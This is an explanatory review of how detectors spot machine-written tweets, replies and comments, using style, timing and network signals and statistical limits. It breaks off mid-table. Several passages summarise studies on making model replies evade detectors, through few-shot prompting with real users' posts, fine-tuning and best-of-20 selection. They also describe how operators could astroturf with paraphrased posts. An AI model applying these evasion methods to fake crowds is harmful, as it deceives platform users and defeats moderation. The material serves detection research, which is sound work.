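# Detecting AI-written short posts: style, timing and network signals, and how they weaken as language models change

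## What is being detected and how success is measured

A machine-written post is a short, informal online text, such as a tweet, comment or reply, written by a language model. Language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large bodies of text and then continue or answer the text a user supplies. A detector is any program that scores a text, or the account that published it, for signs of machine authorship. Much of the interest in detectors comes from astroturfing, which means faking a crowd of supporters or opponents. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, point out that a faked crowd need not spread any falsehood, so tools that look for disinformation will miss it.

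The definition depends on who or what wrote the words, not on who published them. A chatbot's reply that someone pastes under their own name is machine-written, but a person's old jokes are not, even if a program reposts them on a timer. Geng and Poibeau (2025) write in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no consistent definition of what they are trying to detect, and that most detectors cover only the output of the most common, most direct prompts. Edited text is even harder to classify. One benchmark that Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* labelled human texts as AI prose after edits that changed a median of 2% of their words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies its "AI-assisted" label only past a certain amount of editing, so they did not score it on edited texts. Some apparent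 detector errors are therefore disagreements about how much editing makes a text AI-written.

*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2021), the first dataset of machine-written tweets, contains 25,572 tweets posted on Twitter, half of them by 23 bots that imitated 17 people. The bots ranged from simple word-chain programs to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The best of 13 detectors labelled about 90% of the tweets correctly, and the GPT-2 tweets were the hardest to detect. Because these generators are many generations old, the 90% figure is also out of date.

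### How a model produces text, and why it leaves traces

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software draws "all", the next step starts from "So long and thanks for all".

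The operator can change the odds. The usual control is temperature, a number τ that divides each score u before the conversion to probabilities:

p(token) = exp(u/τ) / (sum of the same quantity over all tokens)

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95 and the output becomes nearly fixed.

At low temperatures, a model mostly picks its most likely tokens, which makes the text more predictable. Perplexity measures this predictability as the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability a model gives each token. A text whose every token had a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) took 2,000 human texts and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small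 model from Meta, generate counterparts under 37 settings. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, while the machine texts had 4.1 at a temperature of 0.7 and 38.1 at a temperature of 1. The common belief that machine text is more predictable than human text therefore holds only at some settings, and a reader of a post can't know which setting was used.

Training also affects a model's style. A base model is trained only to predict text. Most public assistants are instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests and hold a conversation. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave several models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The base versions of Llama 3 used most grammatical constructions at roughly human rates, but the instruction-tuned versions wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style regardless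 of genre. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs. Since the two kinds of Llama share their earlier training, the tuning probably caused the difference between them.

### Why posts are harder than essays

Detectors work well on long texts at the end of 2026. Desai and colleagues tested them on essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and similar documents, averaging 751 words. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged at most about one human text in 10,000.

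Little of this carries over to a 40-word reply, because a short text has fewer places for a stylistic habit to appear. If "tapestry" appears in 23% of 500-word texts and is equally likely at every word, it will appear in about 2% of 40-word texts. Real habits are not spread so evenly, but any marker of this type will appear in a smaller share of short texts than long ones.

Informality adds a separate difficulty because people fill their posts with slang, misspellings, emojis, links and swearing, while the standard grammatical measures come from longer and more formal writing. Dawkins and colleagues had to add counts of mentions, links, emojis and typos to get a useful picture of tweets. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), a search for machine-written text on Reddit, reports that detectors trained on news and essays also lose accuracy on conversation. The researchers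 kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, on the ground that shorter ones give unreliable results. This cut their collection from 38.1 million comments to 9.0 million.

### Where the evidence can lie

When an account has replied to political threads every day for a month, the wording of a single reply is the most obvious evidence of AI writing but usually the weakest. All of its replies together give more evidence, since a habit that is invisible in one post may be plain in two hundred. Stylometry, which measures style through countable features such as word choice, length and punctuation, can be applied to one reply or to all of them. Pooling by account also looks promising because La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments often came from a small fraction of users.

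Detectors can also use signals outside the text, such as when an account posts, how often, and how quickly it replies. They can examine its links to other accounts too, and coordination detection looks for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Finally, the company that runs the model may have built in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens that it can later test for with a secret key.

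Dawkins and colleagues, whose own experiments used only text, recommend combining text with account and network evidence. This needs care because the signals are evidence of different things. Round-the-clock posting is a sign of automation, but a scheduler can also post human-written slogans around the clock. Coordinated posting may be the work of paid staff. Only the wording and the watermark bear directly on whether a model produced the text.

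### Measuring success

A detector usually gives each post a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written posts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written posts it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true-positive rate can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) use a sound procedure in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a large pool of human-written abstracts, then measured how much machine-written text it flagged.

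AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It suits comparisons between detectors, but it can mislead anyone who has to act on individual flags, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of machine posts at a low false-positive rate. For example, a detector that scores half of all machine posts above every human post and cannot separate the other half from human writing has an AUROC of 0.75 and catches about 50% of machine posts at a 1% false-positive rate. A detector that gives both groups bell-shaped scores of equal spread, with the machine average a little under one standard deviation higher, also has an AUROC of 0.75 but catches about 9% at the same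 false-positive rate.

An AUROC can also fall below 0.5. Dubois and colleagues lowered the AUROC of some detectors from 0.99 to 0.01 by changing only the generation settings. At 0.01, a detector still separates the two groups almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed.

Even when a detector catches most machine-written posts and wrongly flags few human ones, how far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that are machine-written. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, and its detector catches 70% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones.

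| | 5% machine-written | 0.5% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Machine-written posts flagged | 35,000 | 3,500 |
| Human posts | 950,000 | 995,000 |
| Human posts flagged | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| All flags | 44,500 | 13,450 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 21% | 74% |

With 5% machine-written posts, about one flag in five is wrong. With 0.5%, nearly three in four are wrong, although the detector is exactly the same. In general, with base rate b:

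share of flags that are correct = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Both base rates are realistic for at least some communities. La Cava and colleagues estimated that machine-written comments were marginal on Reddit from 2022 to 2024, with monthly peaks of 8.5% in a forum for teenagers and 1.3% in the main politics forum. Those figures are dated and cover only long comments. They also come from a detector, so false positives can inflate them when few comments are machine-written. In the right-hand column above, for example, the detector flags 1.3% of all posts when the true share is 0.5%. La Cava and colleagues set a very strict threshold to limit this error.

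Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is misleading when few posts are machine-written. In the right-hand column the detector is 98.9% accurate, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. Many studies, including TweepFake, report accuracy on sets that are half human and half machine-written. Accuracy is a fair measure on those sets, but their mixture doesn't resemble that of any real platform.

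The most effective remedy is a much lower false-positive rate. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. At that rate, the right-hand column would contain about 200 false flags instead of 9,950, and roughly one flag in nineteen would be wrong. But because this estimate rests on a single error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%, which would make nearly one flag in four wrong. The rate may also differ for tweets, which are very unlike scientific abstracts.

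### Three causes of decay

Detectors get worse over time. A falling true-positive rate looks much the same whatever the cause, but some causes are much easier to address than others.

Model turnover is the replacement of the models in use by newer ones. A new model writes differently from the models a detector was trained on, and the detector may miss its text for that reason alone. Nakajima and Mizuno found that one detector caught only 3.8% of abstracts rewritten by a new Meta model. Retraining fixes this problem, and detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9%. But retraining has to wait until the defender has samples from the new model.

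An operator can deliberately make a model write more like people by fine-tuning it on human posts, which means training it a little further, or by putting examples of them in the prompt. Fine-tuning cost Dawkins and colleagues between 3 cents and 26 dollars per model. Retraining the detector helps less here, because a sensible operator keeps the adapted model private and the defender has nothing to train on. Even with samples, the defender may recover only part of the lost performance, since the adapted posts are closer to human ones.

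The remaining cause is convergence, a real narrowing of the gap between human and machine writing. It can come from better models or from people picking up the habits of the models they use. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people who write with a model converge in style, even when their models come from different companies. This suggests convergence, but text written with a model's help is already partly machine text. Speech is better evidence because models don't edit live conversation, and *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a 2026 study of conversations between people and AI, cites causal evidence that using language models changes how people speak. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap to keep narrowing but not to close entirely. How far it has narrowed in tweets is much less clear.

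Retraining cannot repair convergence, and a short argument shows why. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that human writing and machine writing give to any one set of texts. The texts that a detector flags form such a set. Its true-positive rate is the probability of that set under machine writing, and its false-positive rate is the probability under human writing. So, for every possible detector:

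TPR − FPR ≤ total variation distance

If the distance between human and machine posts shrank to 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human posts could catch at most 11% of machine ones, however much training data it had. Retraining moves a detector closer to this limit, but the limit falls as machine posts become more like human ones. This limit applies to judging a single post by its wording. Small differences can still add up over many posts from the same account, and evidence from posting times, links between accounts or a watermark does not depend on how human the prose sounds.

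## Stylistic differences between machine and human posts

A program can detect a machine-written post from its wording only if models and people write in measurably different ways. Stylometry provides the measurements, and a stylometric classifier turns them into a score, which it uses to decide whether a model wrote the post.

### From counts to a decision

Replies A and B are invented responses to a news post about rail fares. Reply A reads, "lol they raised it AGAIN?? my train was an hour late today 😂" Reply B reads, "It is frustrating to see fares rise while service remains unreliable. Commuters deserve better than this."

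The classifier first measures three features of a post: letters per word, emoji, and words in capitals. Real classifiers use from a dozen to a few hundred features. Because the features have different scales, the program subtracts each one's average in the training posts and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how much posts vary. It then multiplies each result by a weight, which is positive if a high value suggests that a machine wrote the post. The averages, standard deviations and weights in this table are invented too.

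| Feature | Average | Standard deviation | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per word | 4.6 | 0.8 | +1.2 | 3.75 | 5.5 |
| Emoji | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Words in capitals | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 |

For reply A, word length contributes 1.2 × (3.75 − 4.6) / 0.8 = −1.28. The emoji contributes −0.50 and the capitals −0.60, which makes a total score s of −2.38. Reply B's total is +1.96. The logistic function converts a score into a probability that the post is machine-written:

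p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This gives 9% for reply A and 88% for reply B, so a threshold of 50% flags only reply B.

During training, the program adjusts the weights until its probabilities fit the labels on many posts marked "human" or "machine" as closely as possible. The weights therefore describe how the human and machine posts in that set differ, which may not be how human and machine posts differ in general.

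Very short posts can also produce extreme values. An angry person might well write "Absolutely disgraceful behaviour, minister", which averages 9.5 letters per word, and this classifier would give it a probability above 99.9% of being machine-written.

### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested how well language models can pass for real users. They collected replies from 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's main politics forum and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts, each treated as one user. Nine open-weight models then imitated each user, writing one-sentence replies to the same kinds of message. Eight of the models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the standard set-up, the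 prompt contained a description of the user that GPT-4o had written from the user's earlier replies.

Pagan and colleagues' detector was BERT, a small neural network that takes the text itself as input instead of a list of features. They trained it on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on replies they had held back. Its accuracy was at least 85% for every language model on every platform. Replies on X were the hardest to tell apart.

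An accuracy of 85% is well above guessing, but far from good enough to act on. If a detector with that accuracy made errors at the same rate on human and machine-written replies, it would wrongly flag 15% of human replies. On a platform where 5% of replies are machine-written, more than three in four flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many more machine-written replies the detector would then miss.

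BERT's labels come without explanations, so Pagan and colleagues also trained a random forest on countable features. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which labels a reply through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The most common label becomes the final one. Toxicity, a score for rude or abusive language, was among the most useful features for nearly every model. The number of hashtags and emoji also helped a lot on X, while word count and average word length were more useful on Bluesky and Reddit. Word count may have helped partly because the models were told to write one sentence and the human users were not.

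The features that distinguished machine posts from human ones also varied by model. On X, hashtag use distinguished the posts of two instruction-tuned models, from the Llama and Mistral families, while emoji use distinguished those of Alibaba's Qwen on all three platforms.

A separate word count across 194 topics and emotions found that the models often differed from people in positive emotion, affection and optimism. The feature rankings show that emotional tone separates the groups, but not which group is ruder or more cheerful. The models are probably too nice, and a later experiment on X supports this, having found too much positive emotion in machine replies.

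Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the models' replies more like human ones. Adding ten of the user's real replies to the prompt lowered the detector's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts by the same user lowered it by another 2 to 10. Adding a description of the user made almost no difference and sometimes made detection easier. Fine-tuning had mixed effects. With the best set-ups, the detector's accuracy against the base models was between 75% and 85%.

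As a last step, each model wrote 20 replies to every message, and a separate classifier picked the one that looked most human. This usually lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues summarise the final range as 70 to 80%, and no set-up reduced accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. By this stage, hashtags and emoji mattered less, average word length was the strongest feature on all three platforms, and toxicity had become more important on X and Reddit. It seems that an operator can fix a post's format fairly easily but has more trouble correcting its toxicity.

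These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. It was trained on labelled replies from the same model and prompt it was meant to catch, and a platform facing an unknown operator would not have those replies. The models it had to detect, meanwhile, were mostly small and are now at least a year old.

### Why base models blend in better

The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus, a Swiss model, were the hardest to detect in the standard set-up. Pagan and colleagues suggest that training a model to be a helpful assistant also gives its writing regular patterns. This is plausible because base models learn to continue text that includes a great deal of informal writing, where untidy, irritable replies are ordinary. Instruction tuning rewards answers that users and raters like, and these tend to be polite and complete.

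Reinhart and colleagues found the same gap between base and instruction-tuned models in longer texts. They counted 66 features, mostly grammatical constructions, from a set that the linguist Douglas Biber developed. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "citing poor health" in "The minister resigned, citing poor health", two to five times as often as people. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "implementation". A random forest that had to assign each text to a human or to one of six models was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

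A one-line reply has little room for participial clauses, so these rates won't transfer directly to posts. Differences in register may transfer better. Reply B above contains no rare construction, but it is calm, grammatical and finished, unlike most replies to news about train fares.

It is less clear whether larger models are harder to detect. In Pagan and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than smaller Llama models, and sometimes easier. Reinhart and colleagues likewise found that grammatical differences from human writing persist in larger models. One possible reason is that extra size mostly improves knowledge and reasoning, which matter little in a one-sentence reply.

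But this was a single large model, and there is also contrary evidence. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained classifiers of the same type as in the rail-fare example on 14 features of long English texts. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families.

| Family | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
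|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Llama | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen | 99.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 98.8% | 79.5% |

The larger model was harder to detect in three of the four families, and the difference was very large for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. So the claim that larger models are no harder to detect is safe only for Llama imitating particular people in one-line replies.

### Sounding human and saying what the person said

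Pagan and colleagues also measured how close the machine replies were in meaning to the real ones. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. A score of 1 means the two replies have nearly identical meanings, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the median similarity for the standard prompt and for two ways of choosing among the 20 candidates.

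| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most human-looking of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Suppose the real user answered a rail company's apology with "sure, blame the weather again". A model might write "lol no way", which sounds like a person but makes a different point, or "Blaming the weather once more is not a convincing excuse", which keeps the point but sounds too formal.

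Pagan and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between style and meaning, but their numbers support a slightly weaker claim. The most human-looking candidate was also the closest in meaning in only 5 to 10% of cases, and chance alone would give 5%. This is roughly what one would see if the two qualities were unrelated and choosing for one only meant giving up the chance to choose for the other. The prompting experiments provide better evidence of a real conflict, because the prompts that made replies harder to detect also moved them further from what the user had said.

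This is a serious problem for researchers who use models as stand-ins for real people, but an astroturfing operator can mostly ignore it, because a fake supporter doesn't have to say what a particular real person would say.

### Further tests on X and Weibo

In a second experiment on X, described in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gathered millions of English and German replies to political posts from the first half of 2023. They gave Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight chat model, three earlier exchanges by a user and asked it to answer a fourth post in the same style. One version of the model worked from the prompt alone, and another was first fine-tuned on 5,000 such examples. They then used a classifier to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned.

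Münker and colleagues report F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best combination of features scored 0.80 for prompted replies in English and 0.83 in German, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for fine-tuned replies. Simple weighted word counts did nearly as well on the prompted replies, at 0.78 and 0.83, so most of the detectable difference was in vocabulary. Prompted replies had unusual patterns of conjunctions such as "and" and "because", which Münker and colleagues take as a sign of overly complex sentences. They also expressed positive emotion much more often than people did.

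The result comes from one model, one platform and 1,000 test prompts per language. Münker and colleagues also removed the users who replied most often, to keep the model from memorising them, but a platform would look for automation in those accounts first.

Replies generated in a laboratory may differ from those that real bots post. In *Linguistic Differences between AI and Human Comments in Weibo*, Li and Zhang (2025) used 463,382 comments from real interactions between people and accounts run by language models on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. They designed stylometric features for Chinese social media, and a lightweight neural classifier trained on these features reached an F1 of 91.8%.

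This is the highest score of the three studies, and it is more relevant to platforms because it comes from real comments. But it is hard to compare with the others because F1 depends on the proportions of human and machine comments in the test set. If the test set were evenly mixed and the classifier had the same error rate on both kinds of comment, an F1 of 91.8% would mean wrongly flagging about 8% of human comments. The classifier also learned from bots already active on Weibo, whose habits may reflect a few operators' prompts as much as language models in general.

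Another Chinese dataset, *RedNote-Vibe* (2025), covers five years of posts on the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu, ending in July 2025. Interpretable psychological and linguistic features separated human from machine posts in this dataset too.

### Which features carry over

The clues so far vary with the platform and the model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) looked for clues that apply more widely by measuring 284 features in texts from 30 models and ten genres, including news, stories, reviews and scientific writing. Each model received the first 30 words of a human text and continued it.

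Only one group of features, which El Attar and colleagues call lexical richness, was consistently useful. It consists of the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words), lexical density (the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and a count of rare words. With all 284 features, their classifier had an F1 score of 0.83 on familiar genres and models. Removing the three richness measures lowered the score to 0.69, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

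They then tested the classifier on four new genres, with texts by OpenAI's GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6-sol. It scored 0.81 with all 284 features and 0.89 with only the three richness measures. The other 281 features made it worse, presumably because they captured quirks of the training texts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites an earlier count of 27 models and names lexical density as the stable measure, but density is only one of the three richness measures.

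Shan and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and texts. Machine texts scored about two standard deviations higher than human texts on lexical diversity, their name for the type-token ratio, and about one standard deviation higher on entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its use of words. Most other features mattered only for certain genres or models. Classifiers using all 14 features were right 92% of the time across the eight open-weight models, but only 82% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4 mini, two newer commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, letter frequencies and a readability formula were more useful than lexical diversity.

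The most stable features are close to useless on a single short post. No word repeats in reply A or in reply B, so both have a type-token ratio of 1. When no word repeats, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of words (3.6 for reply A and 4.0 for reply B), so it only measures length. The rare-word count includes words that occur only once in the whole collection of texts, so it depends on what else is in the collection, and every typo raises it.

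El Attar and colleagues' results show the same pattern. On news articles the classifier scored at least 0.98 against both GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. On conversational text it scored 0.49 and 0.44, about what guessing would give. It still ranked those texts better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76, but the threshold it had learned on other data was wrong for them.

In a review of earlier work, Kirichenko notes that machine texts can appear more or less varied than human ones depending on which human texts a researcher compares them with. So even a feature that is useful in every study may not support a fixed rule such as "varied vocabulary means a machine".

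Kirichenko's experiments on 1,882 Russian documents show that a classifier can easily rely on a text's source or formatting instead of its wording. A classifier that used only the identity of each text's source separated human from machine documents perfectly, because the two groups came from different sources. Removing emphasis markers, which left the wording unchanged, changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human". Studies of posts run the same risk when the human posts come from a platform, with its links, mentions and emoji, and the machine posts come straight from a model. Münker and colleagues removed one such difference by dropping replies with links.

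*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in English. Its classifiers, which used 30 features, scored an F1 of 0.97 on one benchmark and 0.80 on another, but did much worse on unfamiliar genres and models. The most influential features differed between the two benchmarks, and the features that helped most on familiar texts were also the most sensitive to changes in genre, formatting and length.

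Part of the reason may be that each model has its own style. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people, but each model's reviews still formed a distinct cluster. A feature that identifies one model may not identify another, and a model's vocabulary also changes between releases.

### When the model only edits

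Many people use a model to fix a post they have already written. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 human texts under 31 instructions, from correcting the grammar to adding detail. They analysed 273,420 of the 279,000 resulting texts.

Editing did not push texts towards the usual machine style. It raised lexical diversity slightly and lowered entropy slightly, whereas both are clearly higher in texts that models write from scratch. Lexical density changed the most, but the direction is unclear because the overall result shows a big fall while the breakdown by type of edit mostly shows small rises.

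When Shan and colleagues set their stylometric classifier to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, it caught 91% of the texts that models had written but only 34% of those that models had edited. EditLens, a neural detector built for edited text, caught 91% of the edited texts at the same false-positive rate. But when a language model had changed no more than a fifth of the words, EditLens scored 58% of the texts as human.

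*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that even minimal AI edits to essays increased the use of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. When people revised essays themselves, the share of any part of speech usually changed by less than 5%. The AI edits also favoured certain words, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones. These findings seem to conflict with Shan and colleagues' result, but both can be true because the 14 features that Shan and colleagues counted don't include pronouns or adjectives, and a detector has to measure the right features to find traces of editing.

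Shan and colleagues studied only long English texts, so applying their findings to posts takes some guesswork. In a 15-word reply, changing three words alters a fifth of the text. If someone asks a model only to fix the spelling, any stylometric detector will probably still classify the post as human, which is the right outcome for someone writing in a second language. If they ask it to "make this sound better", it may replace most of the words, and the result could be hard to tell from a post the model wrote itself.

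Widespread use of AI to polish posts could also change how people's posts read. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that AI writing tools make styles more alike while leaving the meaning largely intact, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) links the launch of ChatGPT to a sharp drop in how much the complexity of online writing varies, although this evidence is correlational. If people's posts become more alike because they use the same tools, a classifier trained on older human posts will start to flag them as AI-written.

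Operators could also exploit light editing by writing one complaint by hand and asking a model for 200 slight rewordings, each of which might stay close to the human original in style. The posts would also be close to one another in meaning, which coordination detection could pick up.

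## How much evidence one post carries, and what more posts add

A careful human writer could have produced reply B, the polished complaint about rail fares. If people and models write such replies about equally often, no detector can tell from the words alone whether a person or a model wrote this one. This overlap limits how well any detector can classify a single post, but a detector can do better with more posts from the same account.

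### The limit for a single post

Total variation distance (TV) measures this overlap. It is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a human-written text is in the set and the probability that a machine-written one is. If 40% of human replies and 60% of machine replies end in a full stop, TV is at least 0.2. TV is 0 if people and models write every possible reply equally often, and 1 if they never write the same reply.

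Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this distance into a limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from the rule that the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, the best conceivable detector's curve starts at TV, rises in a straight line to 1 at a false-positive rate of 1 − TV, and stays there. The area under this curve is the right-hand side of the formula. For a TV of 0.2, the area is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

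The best possible detector compares how probable a text is under machine writing with how probable it is under human writing. Real detectors only approximate this, because nobody knows those probabilities exactly. At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the best possible detector's AUROC lies between 0.60 and 0.68. It usually falls below the upper limit, because few pairs of distributions allow the maximum gap between true and false positive rates at every threshold. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones takes a TV of at least 0.89.

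Test results give a rough estimate of the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI posts, because TV is at least a detector's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. On a balanced test set, 85% accuracy means a difference of 0.70 between those rates. If Pagan and colleagues' test sets were balanced, TV was therefore at least 0.7 for one-line replies by small, unadapted models, and still at least 0.4 to 0.6 after their best attempts to make the replies look human. A TV of 0.2 is a pessimistic assumption by comparison, since it would limit every detector to 60% accuracy on a balanced test set.

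Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation (TV) distance between human and AI text to shrink as models improve. To test this, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the sequences from human web text with those from four sizes of GPT-2. The distance fell as the model grew. This is weak evidence about today's posts, because the method ignores everything about a token except its group. GPT-2 is also a base model, while most public assistants are instruction-tuned, which makes their text easier to tell from human writing.

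The evidence in a post also depends on what the detector already knows about the writer. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written them. It named the right username for 31% of the comments overall, 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for users with none. The most likely explanation is that the model had seen far more of the active users' writing in training, so it was comparing each comment with hundreds of earlier ones. A detector has no such history for a new account run by a language model.

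### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that practical decisions rarely rest on one text. Someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can read all its posts. The relevant distance is then between sets of n human posts and sets of n machine posts. If the posts are independent, this distance grows towards 1 as n increases, unless the single-post TV is exactly 0.

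The full stops show why. In 100 replies, a human account will end about 40 with a full stop and a machine account about 60, so a platform could flag any account with 50 or more. To get the wrong answer, an account has to land about ten replies away from its average, which becomes rarer as the number of replies grows. A standard inequality puts the chance of each type of error at no more than exp(−n TV²/2), which gives:

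TV for n posts ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−n TV²/2)

With a single-post TV of 0.2, the distance is at least 0.73 for 100 posts and 0.96 for 200. The formula underestimates the distance, and an exact calculation for the 100 replies gives error rates of only about 3% for human accounts and 2% for machine ones. Below 35 posts, the formula gives a negative number, which is not a useful lower bound.

Any fixed gap can be detected with enough posts, but the number needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the gap quadruples it. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.9 takes about 150 posts when TV is 0.2 and about 15,000 when TV is 0.02, which is more than most accounts will ever publish.

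The two results are compatible because Chakraborty and colleagues use the same AUROC formula, but with the distance between bundles of texts instead of the distance between single texts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, also attributes the apparent disagreement to the pessimistic result leaving out how many texts a detector has and how long they are. With a TV of 0.2, the AUROC limit is 0.68 for a moderator judging one reply from a new account, and at least 0.96 for a moderator with 100 independent replies.

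Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on passages written by people and by GPT-2. A simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 73% when it judged one passage and 97% when it judged two from the same source. This is a larger jump than independent evidence should produce. If the scores were bell-shaped, a second passage would raise 73% to about 81%. Even with the most favourable scores, if the best possible detector had an AUROC of 73% on one passage, it could not exceed 96% on two. Either the single-passage classifier was far from the best possible, or something else helped with the pairs. For example, if the same passage appeared in both a training pair and a test pair, the classifier may have recognised it. It is credible that a second passage improves detection, but the size of this improvement is probably a poor guide to how much a second post adds.

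A single text also becomes easier to attribute as it gets longer, even though each token depends on the ones before it. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) tested whether a particular model wrote a text by measuring how improbable the text is under that model, averaged over its tokens, and comparing this with the usual figure for the model's own output. They proved that the risks of wrongly attributing a text to the model and of missing one it wrote both fall exponentially with length, and that for some pairs of models no test can do better than exponential decline.

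This is partly why long documents are much easier to classify than short replies. A watermark deliberately widens the gap between AI and human text, so detection takes less text.

### Averaging the scores of an account

Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal spread, with the machine average 0.66 standard deviations higher. Its AUROC on single posts is then 0.68. (Bell curves do not reach the limit in Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, so this takes a TV of about 0.26, not 0.2.)

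Now let the platform average the scores of n posts from each account. The distance between the human and machine averages stays the same, but chance variation shrinks by a factor of √n, so the gap grows to 0.66√n standard deviations. The new AUROC is:

AUROC = Φ(0.66 √n / √2)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For five posts, the formula gives Φ(1.05), or 0.85. The table also shows the share of machine accounts the platform would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. The last column does not assume that posts are independent, as explained below.

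| Posts averaged | AUROC, independent posts | Machine accounts caught, independent posts | AUROC, similar posts within an account |
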